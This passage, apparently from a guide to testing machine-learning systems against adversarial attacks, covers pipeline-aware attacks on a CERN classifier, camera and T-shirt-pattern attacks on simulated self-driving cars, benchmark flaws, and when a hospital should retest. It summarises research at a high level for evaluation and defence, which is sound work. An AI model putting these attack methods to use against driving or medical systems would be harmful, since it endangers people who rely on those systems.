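Before classification, CERN's software rescales each window to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then adds zeros to bring it to a fixed length. A standard attack that changes the classifier's input directly ignores both steps. It can change the added zeros or produce a window whose mean is no longer 0, which is impossible for a real signal after rescaling. By the attack software's count, only 9.5% of windows withstood this attack. The team then converted each altered input back into a signal, ran it through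 the whole pipeline, and counted the attack as successful only if the signal was valid and still changed the label. By this measure, 76.7% of windows withstood it.

Under an attack designed for the whole pipeline, 79.4% of windows kept their original label in one software library and 83.8% in another. These figures include labels that were wrong before the attack. Since the classifier mislabels about 6% of unaltered windows, robust accuracy as usually defined could be up to 6 percentage points lower.

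The validity check may also be too lenient. Another simple attack, which corrected the scaling and the added zeros afterwards, left only 66.9% of windows unchanged even after the check, a stronger result than that of the purpose-built attack. The check covered the size of the change and the added zeros, but apparently not whether the two monitors shared the noise as required, so some of the counted examples may be impossible in practice.

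Adversarial training raised the result from 79.4% to 86.2%, and from 39.2% to 57.8% at twice the budget, without reducing ordinary accuracy. The test set had only 296 windows, though, and the reported gain in ordinary accuracy amounts to about one window.

When there is no attacker, a worst-case test is most useful if the system passes. A failure shows that some plausible noise pattern could change the label, but random noise may almost never form that pattern. To find out how often ordinary noise would change the label, Fink and colleagues would need to simulate or record large amounts of it.

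CERN's operators also look at a curve of the classifier's outputs over time, so one wrong label would appear as a brief blip. The team therefore looked for a single perturbation that would mislead the classifier for longer, and on one recording found one that smoothly changed the label from "aligned" to "partly aligned" across a run of neighbouring windows. An operator could miss the right position and have to repeat the scan. Tracking over time and human review both work well against isolated errors, but less well against persistent ones.

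### Closed-loop driving tests

In a self-driving car, an error also changes what the camera records next. A test is closed-loop if the model's decisions affect its later inputs, and open-loop if the inputs are fixed in advance. *LaWanle* (2026) explains that NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, scores each planned route separately, so the model never receives a view that its plan produced.

Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, used NAVSIM to attack four models that plan a car's route. With a budget of 8/255, they reported an attack success rate of 100% on all four, but collision rates of 26% to 51%. The team also digitally pasted randomly patterned patches onto vehicles in the camera images. These patches counted as successful attacks 42% to 55% of the time, although they changed collision rates by less than one percentage point. A car manufacturer should therefore ask for the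 collision rate and compare it with the rate for a random patch.

In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) ran a closed-loop test in the driving simulator CARLA. They hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put the picture on pedestrians' T-shirts. With one pedestrian, the driving model reported more stop signs than usual, but the car did not stop for them in any of ten drives. When two pedestrians each wore half of the picture and walked alongside the car, it stopped in five of ten drives. It never stopped when the same pair stood still.

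The hidden pattern may have contributed little to stopping the car. A moving pair wearing the plain flower stopped it in three drives out of ten, and a pair in ordinary shirts stopped it once. Ten drives are too few to distinguish the altered flower's five stops from the plain flower's three. On the detector that the team used to design the pattern, the altered flower succeeded far more often than the plain one (32.6% of the time compared with 0.7%).

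The team chose this driving model because it was the only one of 27 that stopped properly at stop signs. Some of the others might have passed the same test by ignoring stop signs, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence of robustness unless the car also responds correctly to real signs.

Closed-loop results can also be erratic. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested two driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, on one simulated route of 1.1 kilometres. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by penalties for collisions and traffic offences:

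| Attack on the cameras | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur in every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur in every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
| Severe electromagnetic interference in every frame | 0.3 | 60 |
| The same, in every 4th frame | 100 | 12.6 |
| The same, in every 11th frame | 21.6 | 100 |

Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's smaller losses to a safety controller that restricts its actions. The controller also made it so cautious that it ran out of time even when there was no attack. The results for blur are plausible, but those for interference follow no clear pattern. With one route and one score per setting, chance could explain many of the differences, because a single collision with another vehicle lowers the score from 100 to 60. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which attacks driving models that reason in words, also found that disturbing an already unstable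 drive can replace one failure with another. Testers therefore need many drives per setting, including many without an attack.

Open-loop tests can lead developers to choose the wrong defence. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares ways of retraining a planner on dangerous scenes. Retraining on one set of adversarial scenes gave the best results on an open-loop adversarial test, but the planner then crashed in 38.8% of closed-loop tests, up from 37.5% before retraining. Retraining on scenes designed around the planner's own weaknesses cut the crash rate to 19.2%.

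Closed-loop benchmarks can also have faults. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examined Bench2Drive, the most widely used benchmark of this kind for driving models that turn camera images directly into driving decisions. The benchmark's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still, and its default software could replace a model's steering with its own.

Simulators may also hide timing problems. In the tests by Sahu and colleagues, the simulated world paused until the driving model responded, so a slow response could do no harm. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, instead used small robot cars and assumed that the attacker had already broken into the cars' software. Running PGD on a car's own computer disturbed the steering and slowed image processing.

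Testers can repeat one test at several levels of a system to find out which part causes or prevents a failure. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) applies the same image disturbances to a model alone, to a set-up that includes the car's hardware, and to a full-size car on a public road. If the system passed only the road test, the manufacturer would know that the rest of the car was compensating for a weak model, and that changing those parts could expose the weakness.

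### When to repeat a test

A result describes one version of a system in one setting. Wang and colleagues reported the successful stop-sign attacks to the car's manufacturer. If the manufacturer has since changed the software, the 100% success rate may no longer apply, and an update to one of the other cars could equally have made it vulnerable. The hospital should record the version of every component it tests and decide in advance which changes require a new test:

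| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A retrained model, even with the same design and data | Every relevant attack |
| New scanner software or preprocessing | Adversarial examples, through the whole pipeline |
| A different threshold or rule for human review | Attacks aimed at the new threshold |
| New users, or a looser limit on queries | Black-box attacks and membership inference |
| A new scanner or group of patients | Ordinary accuracy and adversarial examples on the new scans |
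| A stronger published attack | That attack, even if the system hasn't changed |

Saved adversarial examples provide a quick first check after an update. If they still work, the weakness remains, but the hospital learns little if they fail, because an attacker would design new ones for the new version.

Updates also add to the privacy risk. If a patient's scan is in the training data for two versions, an attacker who kept the first version's scores can combine them with the second's. Removing the scan from the second version's training data doesn't undo what the first version revealed. With differential privacy, the simplest way to bound the combined risk is to add up the versions' privacy budgets. Twelve monthly versions with ε = 1 each would have a combined ε of 12, and the formal guarantee would then offer almost no protection. More precise accounting can lower the total.

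Sometimes the data changes while the software stays the same. CERN planned to shut down its collider for three years from 2026 for an upgrade that will greatly increase the number of collisions. The noise budget from Fink and colleagues describes the collider before the upgrade, so CERN would need to measure the noise again before relying on the test. Benchmark results on shifted data suggest that a hospital faces the same problem on a smaller scale when a scanner ages or the mix of patients changes.

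The hospital can spot some kinds of drift before diagnoses are confirmed, which can take weeks. Each month, it can attack the new scans and count how many labels change, much as Fink and colleagues did. A sudden rise in the count would be a reason to run the full test. The count can't show whether the original labels were right, so the hospital still has to check ordinary accuracy once the diagnoses arrive.

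Query limits need checking against real use. A limit of 100 queries a day only delays an attack that needs 1,000 queries, which would take ten days with one account or one day with ten. The limit is even less effective against membership inference, which may need only one query per person. If the hospital's black-box test assumed 100 queries in total, staff should check the logs for users who have made more over several months, and repeat the test with the highest total they find.
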